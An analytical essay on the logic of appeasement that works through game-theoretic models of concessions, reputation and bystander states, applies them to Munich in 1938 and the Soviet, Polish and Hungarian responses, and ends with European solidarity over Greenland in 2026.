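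The same arithmetic can cover a concession of a third country's land. If Britain gives no weight to Czechoslovakia's loss of land, its own loss from a successful concession falls from 10 to zero, and the threshold falls from 50 to 43 per cent. The change is small because the worst outcome is the later war, which Britain has to fight itself. Losing the Czechoslovak army also makes that war worse for Britain. If this raises Britain's loss in the later war from 70 to 85, the threshold rises to 53 per cent, higher than when Britain minded about the land. So even a government that cares nothing for the sacrificed state may have selfish reasons not to sacrifice it.

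### Why concessions come in series

Powell finds that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions. Another invented example shows why this may be reasonable, even though it can look like a failure to learn. Suppose the state thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the aggressor wants one concession, a 40 per cent chance that it wants two, and a 20 per cent chance that it will never stop. The state loses 10 with each concession. The loss from war is 40 at the start, 70 after one concession and 100 after two.

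| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Fight at once | 40 |
| Concede once, fight at the second demand | 46 |
| Concede twice, fight at the third demand | 32 |

The second demand lowers the chance of limited aims from 80 to 67 per cent, but this is still high enough to make a second concession worthwhile. Conceding once and no more is the worst of the three plans, though it sounds the most prudent. A state that follows the best plan will still look foolish one time in five, when it ends up with losses of 100 in a war it could have fought with losses of 40. Munich looks like such a case, but one bad outcome does not show that the odds were unfavourable.

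A concession also reveals less than the example suggests if the aggressor can disguise its aims. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, a University of Virginia dissertation, starts from the common view that a rising state has strong reasons to hide hostile aims while it is still weak, so its good behaviour proves little. An aggressor of either kind would have promised, as Hitler did, that the Sudetenland was his last territorial claim. The dissertation proposes that the declining state offer limited opposition even to a rising state that is cooperating. Hiding hostile aims then brings less reward, and hostile states are more likely to reveal them.

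A state can also test an aggressor by asking for something that only an aggressor with wider aims would mind giving. Warren Fisher's idea of a supervised vote after German demobilisation would have been such a test, because an aggressor who wanted only to unite willing Germans with Germany had little to lose by accepting it. Hitler's refusal of slower and better supervised arrangements at Godesberg was similar evidence about his aims, though Chamberlain did not see it that way.

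A warning can also test an aggressor's aims. Gurantz and Hirsch (2017), in *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, argue that fear of what an aggressor will do next can make a defender willing to fight over something minor. In the first example's terms, suppose that four aggressors in five have limited aims, so the defender would normally concede. The defender announces that it will fight over one small step. Every aggressor with unlimited aims takes the step anyway, but only a fifth of those with limited aims do. Of the aggressors who take it, 44 per cent have limited aims, which is below one half, so the defender now prefers war. Its threat is therefore believable even though the step hardly matters. Britain did not try this before Berchtesgaden, since Halifax's warning never reached Hitler.

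In Powell's model, the aggressor wants a fixed amount, whatever it has already received. Treisman describes another model, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in which the aggressor's appetite changes. Hirshleifer treats aggression as an inferior good, something people buy less of as they get richer. Concessions make the aggressor richer, so it loses interest in fighting for more. Nothing in Hitler's conduct after Munich suggests that he was this kind of aggressor.

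### Waiting for the second attack

*When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) gives a different reason to hold back. In its model, a challenger can make a small attack and then a larger one. A calculating challenger attacks only if it expects to gain, while a determined one makes the first attack regardless of threats and then tries to withdraw, but may fail. The defender announces beforehand how it will punish each attack, and suffers a loss if it later goes back on its word.

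Threatening to punish only a second attack deters a calculating challenger as effectively as threatening an equal penalty for the first. But the defender has to carry out the threat less often, because some determined attackers will stop after the first attack. If half of them do, its expected losses from punishing fall by half. When everyone knows how strong the defender is, it should never punish the first attack. When they don't know, a strong defender may do better to punish at once and show its strength. A weak one gives way and suffers the second attack, so appeasement does reveal weakness in this case, as its critics say.

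Levine and Ohanian apply the first result to Chamberlain, who gave way over Czechoslovakia and went to war over Poland. They read him as committed all along to punishing the second attack. This is hard to accept, because in the model the defender deters the second attack by announcing the penalty before the first. Britain's nearest equivalent was the guarantee it offered for what was left of Czechoslovakia, but it did not fight when Germany occupied Prague. That occupation also makes Poland at least the third attack rather than the second.

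They also classify aggressors by what they did afterwards. They count Turkey as "sincere" because it made no second large attack after invading Cyprus in 1974, and Hitler as "hard" because he continued his aggression. A government deciding how to respond to the first attack does not yet know what the aggressor will do next.

### Rising powers that stop

Some rising powers never fight the states they overtake. Britain gave up much of its influence in the Americas as the United States grew, and the two countries remained at peace. Across many countries, how fast power shifts explains very little about when wars break out.

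In Powell's model, power shifts whatever the two states do. In newer models, the rising state has to spend money on arms to gain power. This gives the declining state an alternative to both war and a string of small concessions. It can make one large offer and repeat it as long as the rising state does not arm further. Both gain, because the rising state saves the money it would have spent on arms and the declining state keeps its position.

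The declining state must be ready to fight if the rising state takes the offer and arms anyway. By then power has already shifted slightly, but that shift alone would not justify a war. The threat is therefore believable, and the bargain can work, only if the declining state expects many more such shifts and would rather fight than accept them all.

The Anglo-Russian Convention of 1907 fits this pattern. Britain had made limited concessions to Russia in Central Asia in 1873, 1885 and 1895. As Russian railways approached the Afghan frontier, Britain switched to a general settlement that covered Afghanistan, Tibet and Iran, an area of some 3.5 million square kilometres. None of the three was a party to the convention.

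Chamberlain also wanted a general settlement, but he lacked two things that would have made it last. He did not threaten war over further German rearmament. The Czechoslovak frontier, the most valuable thing Britain could have fought to protect if Germany broke the bargain, was already lost.

### The chain-store argument

Britain in 1938 was also watching Italy and Japan, and a state with several possible enemies has to consider what they will learn from its behaviour. Treisman traces this worry to Pericles, who told the Athenians to reject a Spartan ultimatum: "If you give in, you will immediately be confronted with some greater demand." Machiavelli thought that a ruler who yielded to a threat also lost his friends' confidence.

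The modern version began with the economist Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store with branches in a fixed number of towns, where one local competitor after another decides whether to open. The chain threatens each of them with a price war, which would hurt both sides. In the last town the threat is not credible, because the chain has no later competitors to deter and would only lose money by fighting. So the last competitor opens. The one before it can work this out and sees that a price war in its own town would deter nobody, so it opens too. The same reasoning applies in every earlier town, so the chain never fights anyone. Selten called this a paradox because real chain stores do fight.

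In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, solved the chain-store paradox by adding a little doubt about the chain's motives. Suppose competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. Then even a chain that doesn't enjoy them has a reason to fight early, because it wants competitors to think it does. If it gives way even once, they know it doesn't, and they all open stores.

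Applied to states, this is the most rigorous form of the argument against appeasement. A state that would rather not fight should still fight the first challenger, because one war would harm it less than giving in to every challenger.

### Treisman's reply

Treisman objects that wars use up soldiers and money. A state that fights the first challenger may prove its resolve and have too little left to resist the second. His game has one defender and two challengers, who act in turn. Each challenger can hand over what the defender demands, such as a tax or respect for a frontier, or it can refuse and so challenge the defender, who then gives way or fights. The result depends on four quantities:

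- *t* is the stakes, meaning what the defender receives from a challenger that yields.
- *k* is the cost of a fight to each side.
- π is the chance, in the challengers' eyes, that the defender is strong. A strong defender recovers *t* by fighting, and a weak one recovers nothing.
- α is depletion. A strong defender that has already fought once recovers only *t*/α from a second fight. If α is 1, fighting uses up nothing.

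Take *k* = 1, π = 0.8 and *t* = 3, with no depletion. Suppose that both strong and weak defenders would fight the first challenger. The second challenger then learns nothing from seeing a fight, and still puts the chance that the defender is strong at 0.8. If it challenges a strong defender, it loses the stakes and a further 1 from fighting, so 3 + 1 = 4. If it challenges a weak defender, it loses nothing, because a weak defender has no later challengers to deter and gives way. The second challenger therefore expects to lose 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 by challenging and 3 by yielding, so it yields.

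In the chain-store argument, a weak defender loses 1 in a fight it cannot win, then gains 3 from the next challenger. If it had given way, it would have revealed its weakness and gained nothing.

The second challenger yields as long as π(*t* + *k*) is at least *t*, so *t* can be at most *k*π/(1 − π), here 4. The stakes must also be at least *k*, or even a strong defender would not fight over them. Deterrence by fighting is therefore possible for *t* from 1 to 4. At higher stakes, a weak defender can bluff only some of the time. When *t* is 8, it fights half the time.

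Now let α be 2. If the defender fights the first challenger, a second challenger expects to lose only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 by challenging, even if it is certain that the defender is strong. It would lose 3 by yielding, so it challenges. The first fight therefore leads to the second challenge, even though it proved the defender's resolve.

If both kinds of defender give way to the first challenger, the second challenger again estimates a 0.8 chance that the defender is strong, and the defender's forces are intact. The second challenger expects to lose 3.2 by challenging, so it doesn't challenge. A strong defender gets 3 by giving way once and 2.5 by fighting twice. Because strong defenders also give way here, giving way is not a sign of weakness.

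With depletion, fighting can deter only if *t* is between α*k* and α*k*π/(α − π). When α is 2, the lower limit is 2 and the upper limit is 1.33, so no value of *t* works. Appeasement equilibria, in which the defender concedes to the first challenger and the second then backs down, are possible when *t* is between *k* and the smaller of 2α*k* and *k*π/(1 − π). Both of these equal 4, so appeasement can work over the whole range from 1 to 4 in which fighting worked without depletion.

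Treisman's general condition for appeasement relies on the odd belief that a defender who unexpectedly fights must be weak. He concedes that this might seem unreasonable, and also gives the conditions that apply when observers assume that anyone who fights is strong. The table uses these stricter conditions, with *k* = 1 and π = 0.8.

| Depletion (α) | Stakes at which fighting the first challenger deters the second | Stakes at which giving way to the first challenger deters the second |
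|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1 to 4 | Only 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.71 | 1 to 1.5, and 3 |
| 1.8 | None | 1 to 1.8, and 2.25 to 3.6 |
| 2 | None | 1 to 4 |

Fighting stops working once α exceeds 2π, which is 1.6 here. Above that threshold, a second war would bring a strong defender less than five-eighths of what the first did. This assumption does not seem extreme for a state with distant commitments and one main fleet.

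### What follows for reputation

In Treisman's model, an observer cannot tell from one retreat what a state will do when the stakes or costs are different. Oliver Harvey, Halifax's private secretary, wrote in the late 1930s that Britain could not indefinitely be strong in one quarter and weak in another. Treisman argues that a rational state should be inconsistent in this way. He is more sympathetic to Margaret Thatcher's fear that losing the Falklands would endanger Gibraltar and Belize, because the stakes there were similar.

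Likewise, the heavier the burden of a war, the less a state reveals about its resolve by leaving, since a resolute state would leave too. By this reasoning, the United States stayed in Vietnam to protect its reputation long after the war had become so burdensome that withdrawing would not have harmed that reputation.

Treisman's least intuitive result is that a defender facing a more warlike challenger next should fight less hard now. This holds in the version of the model where the defender sets its own demands. A challenger that suffers little from war is hard to impress, so the defender does better to save its strength and to demand less of that challenger.

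Treisman illustrates the model with two empires. Between 1895 and 1902 Britain gave way to the United States over the Venezuelan border, a Central American canal and the frontier between Alaska and Canada. For part of that time it was also fighting the Boer War, with as many as 300,000 troops in South Africa. France did not conclude that Britain was soft. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

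Spain under Philip IV did the reverse. One of his ministers called a monarchy without reputation "a sky without light", and Spain went to war in Bohemia, the Netherlands and Italy partly to protect its reputation. The Italian campaign cut funding for the army in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. By 1640 Spain could not prevent revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

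Treisman says that these cases do not test his argument. Fashoda in particular is weak evidence, since France faced a mobilised British fleet and might have backed down whatever Britain had done about Venezuela. The Spanish case is better evidence because money visibly moved from one front to another.

Treisman also applies the argument to the 1930s. In 1934 Chamberlain, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, proposed cutting imperial defence to pay for an air force that could deter Hitler, and even suggested that Britain give up defending its naval base at Singapore. The Cabinet refused. Treisman concludes that Chamberlain took the German threat seriously from the start and appeased Germany partly because Britain could not defend everything. This fits the warnings from the Chiefs of Staff, but not the trust in Hitler that Chamberlain expressed to the Cabinet after Godesberg. He may have talked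 himself out of his earlier, realistic view of the threat.

Treisman himself points out another weakness of such models. With the same stakes and costs, fighting and conceding can both be equilibria, depending on what observers would infer from an unexpected move. Game theory does little to predict what they would infer, so almost any behaviour can look rational.

### What Treisman's model leaves out

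In Treisman's model, a defender that gives way loses only the stakes, and the first challenger takes them and leaves the game. After Munich, Germany came back within six months, stronger for its gains, which is the danger at the centre of Fearon's model. Treisman considers repeated rounds in a footnote and thinks appeasement can still help a state survive longer if each demand is limited, but he does not let the conceded territory change who would win a later fight.

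This matters because his whole case for appeasement is that it saves resources. In September 1938, Britain and France saved their own armies but lost the use of Czechoslovakia's. Handing over an ally's fortress also depletes the conceding side, possibly more than a war would.

The model also doesn't include a third country that bears the loss, although one of Treisman's own examples does. In the Alaskan dispute, the claim Britain gave up was largely Canada's. When another country bears the loss, the stakes for the conceding power are low, so by Treisman's reasoning observers should learn little about whether it would defend its own territory. They may still learn a good deal about whether it would defend other countries. After Munich, Hitler had some reason to doubt that Britain would fight for Poland, but none to think it would give up British territory.

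### The sceptics on reputation

Reputation theory holds that leaders judge one another by past conduct. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) observe in *Revisiting Reputation* that the theory won acceptance through its clear logic and that few people tested it. Scholars who looked in the archives found surprisingly little evidence for it. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions.

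In 1996 Jonathan Mercer offered a psychological explanation. People tend to attribute conduct they dislike to the other person's character, and conduct they welcome to the circumstances. When an adversary backs down, which is what you wanted, you assume that the situation forced it to and don't count on its happening again. When it stands firm, you decide that it is stubborn by nature. In Mercer's account a state can therefore earn a reputation for resolve among its enemies, but not one for weakness. If he is right, Hitler would have attributed Britain's concession at Munich to its difficulties in September 1938 and would not have counted on another.

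Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, examined how German leaders judged British and French threats during the appeasement crises. If past conduct mattered, each Allied retreat should have made the Germans more dismissive of the next threat. Press found that they instead believed threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them when it moved towards Germany. He concludes that leaders in a crisis look at present forces and stakes, and ignore whether the other side has kept its word before.

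The German generals' alarm in 1938 fits Press's finding well, but that finding does not make Munich any less damaging. The concession helped to move the military balance towards Germany, which would have made British and French threats less credible in 1939 even if the two countries' reputations had not suffered.

### The reply from the dispute records

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the sceptics looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. One of their two reasons is that Press treats reputation and interests as rival explanations, whereas in the game-theoretic models reputation works through beliefs about interests. When a state gives way, others conclude that it cares little about the issue or dreads war. Later they may say only that its interests are weak, without mentioning the concession that led them to think so.

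The other reason is that everybody already knows a state's record before a crisis begins, so during the crisis leaders discuss what is new, such as troop movements and the latest message. The record has its effect earlier, when a government decides whether to start a crisis.

They illustrate this with the Falklands. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain always made a deal over colonial questions and did not use force. The Argentines went through these precedents before the invasion of 1982, so a historian who read only the papers from the weeks after it would find no direct evidence that reputation had mattered.

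To test the idea, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to war. For each pair of countries in each year, they asked whether the first started a dispute with the second. They gave a country a score for bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a score for good reputation if it had fought and won. Each score starts at 1 the year after the dispute and falls by 0.1 a year to zero. They also controlled for the two countries' strength, distance, alliances and form of government.

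| Comparison | Difference in the likelihood of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding for ten years | More than 2.5 times as likely |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country gets into | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out the challenger it yielded to | About 60 per cent more likely |
| Yielded over territory last year, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
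| No military victory for ten years, against a victory last year | 50 per cent more likely |

The link between yielding and later challenges was about as strong after the leader who had yielded left office as it was before.

These effects are large relative to a low baseline risk, since most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years. They are also correlations. A country may give way because it is in trouble, and attract challengers for the same reason. The result holds when the study compares each pair of countries with itself over time, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a country's troubles can come and go.

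The territorial figure is the hardest to interpret. Germany took the Sudetenland and later demanded more, which the data would record as a concession followed by a challenge. Hitler may have concluded that his opponents were irresolute, or he may have gained the means to ask for more, as in Fearon's model. The 60 per cent figure is better evidence that reputation matters, because those challengers had gained nothing from the earlier dispute, although they could still have noticed that the country was weaker.

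The scores also do not record whose land a state gave up, so they cannot show whether a power loses as much reputation when it yields at another country's expense as when it gives up something of its own.

Mercer expected standing firm to improve a reputation and backing down to leave it unharmed. These results suggest he was wrong about backing down. Press may still be right about what German leaders discussed during a crisis, because he studied how leaders judged threats once they were in one, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied who started one.

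Their evidence also gives some support to Treisman, who had suggested testing whether observers generalise more readily between cases with similar stakes. Yielding on other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges than yielding over territory, and the authors could not rule out that it had no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the Cold War belief that a retreat anywhere invites attack everywhere.

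The two sides continued the argument for general readers in War on the Rocks. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo added that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges afterwards than governments that hold firm. *When the world's at stake* accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The dispute records mostly support that narrower point, at least when the two quarrels are about different things.

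## Why other threatened states stay out

Other countries watching a crisis have to work out whether the aggressor will come for them next. In September 1938 the Soviet Union, Poland and Romania all had reason to fear Germany, but none of them fought for Czechoslovakia, and Poland took some of its territory.

The usual explanations are that each threatened state hopes the others will do the fighting, or fears that it will join in and find itself alone. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on either motive. A bystander may understand that threatened states are stronger together but not know whether it is one of them. The title refers to the German pastor Martin Niemöller's lines about a man who kept quiet while the Nazis came for socialists, trade unionists and Jews, and then had nobody left to speak for him.

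### What one attack reveals

In the model, an aggressor faces two countries. Only the aggressor knows how much each is worth to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone else knows only that the first country is worth at least as much to it as the second, perhaps because the aggressor claims some of the first country's land. The aggressor loses *c* on the same scale for each country it attacks, counting soldiers, money and the diplomatic damage of breaking an accepted rule.

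A country that surrenders loses ℓ. A country that fights loses *d*, and ℓ as well if the aggressor wins. The aggressor wins with probability *p*₁ against one country and with a lower probability, *p*₂, against two. With the paper's illustrative values, *p*₁ = 0.8, *p*₂ = 0.2 and *d*/ℓ = 0.4, and with ℓ set to 10, a country loses 10 if it surrenders, an average of 12 if it fights alone, and an average of 6 if both fight. Each country would therefore rather fight than surrender if the other also fights, but not if it must fight alone.

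The game has four steps:

1. The aggressor decides whether to attack the first country.
2. The first country surrenders or fights.
3. If it fights, the bystander sees this and either joins or stays out.
4. If the bystander has not joined, the aggressor decides whether to attack it too. The bystander would now be alone, so it would surrender.

The bystander chooses after seeing the first country fight, so bad timing cannot stop the two from fighting together. If the bystander knew it was next, it would join, since 6 is less than 10, and the first country would fight because it expected help. So the aggressor can take both countries without a fight only if the bystander is unsure whether it is next.

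An attack shows the bystander that the first country is worth at least *c* to the aggressor. The bystander then has to estimate the chance that its own territory is worth that much too, which Che and colleagues call φ(*c*). Staying out costs it φ(*c*)ℓ on average, and joining costs *p*₂ℓ + *d*. Dividing both by ℓ gives the condition for staying out:

φ(*c*) ≤ κ, where κ = *p*₂ + *d*/ℓ.

With the values above, κ is 0.6, so a bystander that puts its chance of being next at 55 per cent should still stay out, even though it expects to be attacked. The first country can work this out too, so it surrenders at once.

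### Why costlier aggression can make division easier

Suppose every combination of values is equally likely, as long as the first country is worth at least as much as the second. Then φ(*c*) equals (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*), which falls as attacking becomes more costly. The table applies the paper's formulas to several costs, assuming that the aggressor gets its preferred outcome whenever more than one is possible.

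| Cost of an attack (*c*) | Chance that the bystander is next (φ) | What the bystander would do | Chance of a first attack | Chance that the aggressor fights or conquers both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | Join | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 74% | Join | 13% | 13% |
| 0.20 | 67% | Join | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 60% | Stay out | 94% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 33% | Stay out | 75% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 11% | Stay out | 36% | 4% |

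When the cost of attacking is low, an aggressor needs little reason to attack anyone, so an attack on one country is a strong warning to the other. The second country would join the war, so many aggressors hold back rather than fight both. At costs from 0.20 to 0.25, no aggressor finds fighting both worthwhile, and there are no attacks.

At 0.25, the bystander's chance of being next has fallen to 60 per cent, which it can tolerate, so it stays out. Without its ally, the first country surrenders if attacked, and every aggressor that values it at 0.25 or more now attacks. The chance of a first attack rises from zero to 94 per cent, and the chance that the second country is also conquered rises from zero to 56 per cent.

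An aggressor willing to accept severe consequences to take one country must want that country badly, and its reason may well not apply to any other. This makes an act that everyone considers unthinkable easier to explain away as an exception. Che and colleagues point to Germany's march into the Rhineland in 1936 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which both governments presented as special cases.

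Sanctions and norms against aggression can still deter if the penalty for attacking is high enough. But the penalty has to exceed about 0.7 before the likelihood of a first attack falls back below its level at 0.10.

The size of the jump also depends on an assumption about expectations. At costs above 0.25 there is a second equilibrium, in which everyone expects the bystander to join and nobody attacks. In an intermediate case, the aggressor cannot be sure how the two countries will respond. Attacks still jump to 94 per cent at the threshold, but they then fall faster, and an aggressor that hoped for surrender sometimes meets a coalition. The paper interprets Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine this way. The condition φ ≤ κ determines when an aggressor can divide its victims, but whether it succeeds depends on what they expect of each other.

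### Wishful thinking, propaganda and treaties

So far the bystander has weighed only the real risk. Che and colleagues then allow for wishful thinking. The bystander may believe that the danger is only a fraction ζ of the true figure, and it gives the comfort of that belief a weight θ. It now stays out whenever φ is at most (1 + θ)κ/(1 + θζ). If it can convince itself that the danger is half its true size (ζ = 0.5) and cares as much about comfort as about the real risk (θ = 1), it will tolerate an 80 per cent chance of being next instead of 60 per cent. Division then becomes possible at a cost of 0.11.

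They offer Chamberlain as an imperfect example and acknowledge Ripsman and Levy's view that he was mainly buying time. His trust in Hitler after Godesberg fits the idea better than his government's rearmament does.

A bystander may also believe that staying out will protect it, because the aggressor will remember the favour. Suppose the cost of an attack is 0.20 and the bystander imagines that its neutrality adds 0.10 to that. The true chance of being next is 67 per cent, but the bystander puts it at 51 per cent and stays out. The Netherlands had some reason to trust neutrality, having stayed neutral throughout the First World War. Belgium returned to neutrality in 1936. Germany invaded both in May 1940.

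A non-aggression treaty with the aggressor gives the bystander some reason for this hope, but can still leave both threatened countries worse off. Suppose the penalty for breaking the treaty is 0.10 for the aggressor and a tenth of the loss from conquest for the bystander, which would break it by joining the fight. Without the treaty, an aggressor with an attack cost of 0.20 does not attack, because the bystander would join the fight. With the treaty, the bystander's risk of being attacked next falls to 51 per cent and the risk it will tolerate rises to 70 per cent, so it stays out. The aggressor then attacks the first country with a probability of 96 per cent, and the overall probability that it goes on to attack the bystander, despite the treaty, is 49 per cent. Poland and Germany signed a declaration of non-aggression in January 1934, and Hitler renounced it in April 1939.

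A defence treaty between the two threatened countries instead penalises the one that stays out. The penalty only has to cover the gap between κ and φ. At a cost of 0.40, where φ is 43 per cent, a penalty worth 17 per cent of the loss from conquest is enough, even if the bystander does not believe it is in great danger. But the penalty has to be real. France had such a treaty with Czechoslovakia and still threatened to stay out.

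The model treats propaganda as a message that shows how much more the aggressor wants the first country than the second. Dwelling on a grievance that exists in only one place, such as the treatment of the Sudeten Germans, makes an attack there look like a local matter. The first victim has the opposite interest, so it tries to persuade its neighbours that more attacks will follow. The formal result assumes that the message is true, but Hitler's was false. Che and colleagues suggest that a false story can still work if it gives a wishful bystander the excuse it wanted for staying out.

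They also add a third country and find that a bystander with a reliable ally has less reason to help the first victim. It can wait, because it will have help if it is attacked later. They use this to explain why Russia might have expected NATO members not to help Ukraine. The explanation also fits France in 1938, which could count on British help if Germany attacked France itself.

The paper uses historical cases as illustrations and does not test its theory on data. Its model also assumes that the aggressor is no stronger after the first conquest, whereas Germany gained a defensible frontier, an arsenal and hard currency. If taking the first country cut the cost of attacking the second from 0.25 to 0.15, the bystander's chance of being next would rise from 60 to 76 per cent, and it would help defend the first country. Germany's neighbours in 1938 therefore had more reason to help Czechoslovakia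 than the basic model allows, so uncertainty about Hitler's aims is less likely to fully explain why they did not.

### The Soviet option

The Soviet Union could hardly have thought that Germany threatened only the Czechs, since Hitler had written in *Mein Kampf* that Germany should seek land in Russia. But the Soviet treaty with Czechoslovakia applied only if France also helped, so in the model the Soviet Union would face a penalty for staying out only if France joined the war.

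On 19 September Beneš asked the Soviet minister in Prague, Sergei Aleksandrovsky, what Moscow would do if France did not keep its word. According to Lukes (2010), in *Stalinova politika do Češkoslovaške v letih 1938-1939*, the Kremlin replied instead about the help it might give as a member of the League of Nations. The reply reached Prague 35 minutes after Beneš had first rejected the Anglo-French proposals.

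Lukes concludes from the Prague archives that the Soviet Union never meant to send military help, with or without France. Much of his case rests on Beneš, who was friendly to Moscow and would have had good reason to use a Soviet offer to shame the French. Beneš's secretary wrote in his memoirs that Beneš had warned him the Soviets would draw Czechoslovakia into a war with Hitler and then abandon it. In 1947 Beneš said he gave in mainly because Aleksandrovsky, the Soviet envoy, had never answered his questions about how help would come.

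Beneš's later statements call for some caution. Czech Communists were accusing him of having spurned Soviet help, so he had a motive to deny that anyone had offered it. He also changed his stories. Lukes noted in *Stalin and Beneš at the End of September 1938* (1993) that Beneš came to describe President Roosevelt's 1938 appeal for peace as a final blow, though he had earlier seen it differently. The Czech files, which contain no record of a Soviet offer, are stronger evidence.

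The case for Soviet sincerity depends largely on troop movements. Marshal Matvei Zakharov, who had served on the Soviet general staff, wrote in his memoirs that the Red Army had regrouped in its western districts and that about 70 divisions were ready to help. An order from the defence commissar dated 21 September does exist. The historian G. Jukes accepted Zakharov's account in 1991. In a 2004 book that drew on Romanian documents, Ragsdale adds that Soviet units had been told they were going to Czechoslovakia, and that Romania was at one point prepared to let them through.

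Lukes answers that every army moves troops in a crisis, and that no evidence links these movements to a plan to intervene. He also cites the German embassy in Moscow, which saw no preparations. One of its diplomats drove from Moscow to Odessa and found no sign that troops were about to move. But he made the trip in late July, two months before the order, so what he saw is not evidence about September.

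Soviet troops would have had trouble reaching Czechoslovakia in any case. The two countries shared no border. Romania had one inadequate railway running west through hilly country, and by Lukes's account King Carol II said openly that he would never allow the Red Army to cross. Aircraft could have flown over Romania, but only two Czechoslovak airfields could take the modern Soviet SB-2 bomber, and one of those was out of range. The two air forces also used different fuel, ammunition, bombs and radios. Rumours that Soviet planes had landed came from Polish, Romanian, Hungarian and Italian sources, and nobody in Czechoslovakia claimed to have seen one.

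The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Chronicle of the Munich Agreement* records that on 12 May the Soviet foreign commissar, Maxim Litvinov, proposed talks with France on practical military help and offered to try to persuade Poland and Romania to let Soviet troops pass. The ministry has an interest in showing that Moscow was willing and Paris was not. Litvinov would also have risked little by making the offer if he expected both countries to refuse.

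Stalin probably would not have fought alone for Czechoslovakia. It is harder to judge what he would have done if France had attacked Germany, because France never did. The Czech politician Rudolf Beran had the impression that the Soviets did not want a war but would have helped as they had in Spain, where they sent arms and advisers.

Lukes thinks the Kremlin hoped that Britain and France would fight Germany while the Soviet Union stayed uncommitted. Part of his evidence is a Soviet ambassador's explanation of the 1939 pact with Hitler, but this is weak evidence of Soviet aims in 1938, because Munich may have changed Stalin's mind. If Lukes is right, the Soviet Union stayed out because it wanted others to do the fighting, which is one of the explanations that Che and colleagues set aside. It could have had this motive even if it was certain that it was one of Hitler's targets.

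### Poland, Romania and Hungary

For Poland and Romania, helping Czechoslovakia meant letting in the Red Army. King Carol thought this would damage Romania and be fatal to Czechoslovakia. In May 1938 the Polish ambassador in Paris told the French foreign minister that Poland would not move if France attacked Germany, and that it would oppose any Soviet attempt to cross Polish territory. Daladier told the Soviet ambassador that he could not even be sure Poland would not stab France in the back.

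Their fear was reasonable. In 1942 the Polish prime minister in exile, Władysław Sikorski, warned Beneš that the Red Army would impose communist governments wherever it went in central Europe. Beneš agreed, and said they could do nothing about it. The model has only one aggressor, so a bystander in it never has to choose between two. One could treat the Soviet danger as a very high cost of fighting, *d*, which would raise κ so high that almost no German threat would make Poland join.

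Poland's position was not quite fixed. Its foreign minister, Józef Beck, hinted several times in 1938 that Poland would fight Germany if France went to war for the Czechs. France and Britain did not follow this up. A Polish government that expected France to give way had little to gain by defending a neighbour with which it had its own dispute.

That quarrel was over Teschen, a small industrial district with a large Polish population, which Czechoslovakia had held since 1920. Poland demanded it on 21 September, the day Prague accepted the Anglo-French proposals, and Hungary made its own claims the next day. Poland sent an ultimatum as soon as the Munich Agreement was signed, and its troops marched in on 2 October. It gained roughly 800 square kilometres, and a few mountain districts in Slovakia at the end of November.

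Hungary gained much more territory. On 2 November the German and Italian foreign ministers met in Vienna and awarded it about 12,000 square kilometres of southern Slovakia and Subcarpathian Rus, Czechoslovakia's eastern tip. Hungary seized the rest of Subcarpathian Rus in March 1939, when Germany occupied Prague.

In Che and colleagues' model, a bystander can either join the victim or stay out. Poland and Hungary took a third option, which was to take some of Czechoslovakia's land for themselves. This option is easy to add to the model. If a bystander gains *g* from the victim's defeat and would lose ℓ if it were conquered itself, it stays out whenever the danger φ is at most κ + *g*/ℓ. When the spoils are worth a tenth of that loss, the danger it tolerates rises from 60 to 70 per cent. An aggressor can therefore keep bystanders neutral by offering them the victim's land, without giving up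 anything of its own.

Hungary's choice is easy to understand because it had lost much of its territory after the First World War and, like Germany, wanted to overturn the peace settlement. Poland's choice is more puzzling because Germany had obvious claims on Polish land too. Less than a year later, Germany invaded Poland from three sides, including from Slovakia, which had become a German client state when Czechoslovakia broke up. The 1934 pact may have reassured the Polish government, but fear of the Soviet Union and the chance to take Teschen probably mattered more.

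### Greenland in 2026

European governments behaved differently when the United States pressured Denmark over Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom with about 56,000 people. The United States has had bases there since the Second World War. In 1946 it secretly offered Denmark $100 million in gold for the island, according to *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026). In March 2025 President Donald Trump told Congress, "One way or the other, we're going to get it," and he would not rule out force.

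The model implies that Denmark should have been easy to isolate. An American attack on a NATO ally would have broken a strong norm, and Greenland's Arctic position gave Washington a reason to want it that applied to no other European territory. Hardly anyone in Paris or Berlin can have thought that France or Germany would be next.

Yet in January 2026 several European countries sent small numbers of troops to a Danish exercise in Greenland. On 17 January Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on eight of them: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. The next day the eight replied in a joint statement, published by the Norwegian government as *Statement by Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden* (2026), that they stood "in full solidarity" with Denmark and the people of Greenland.

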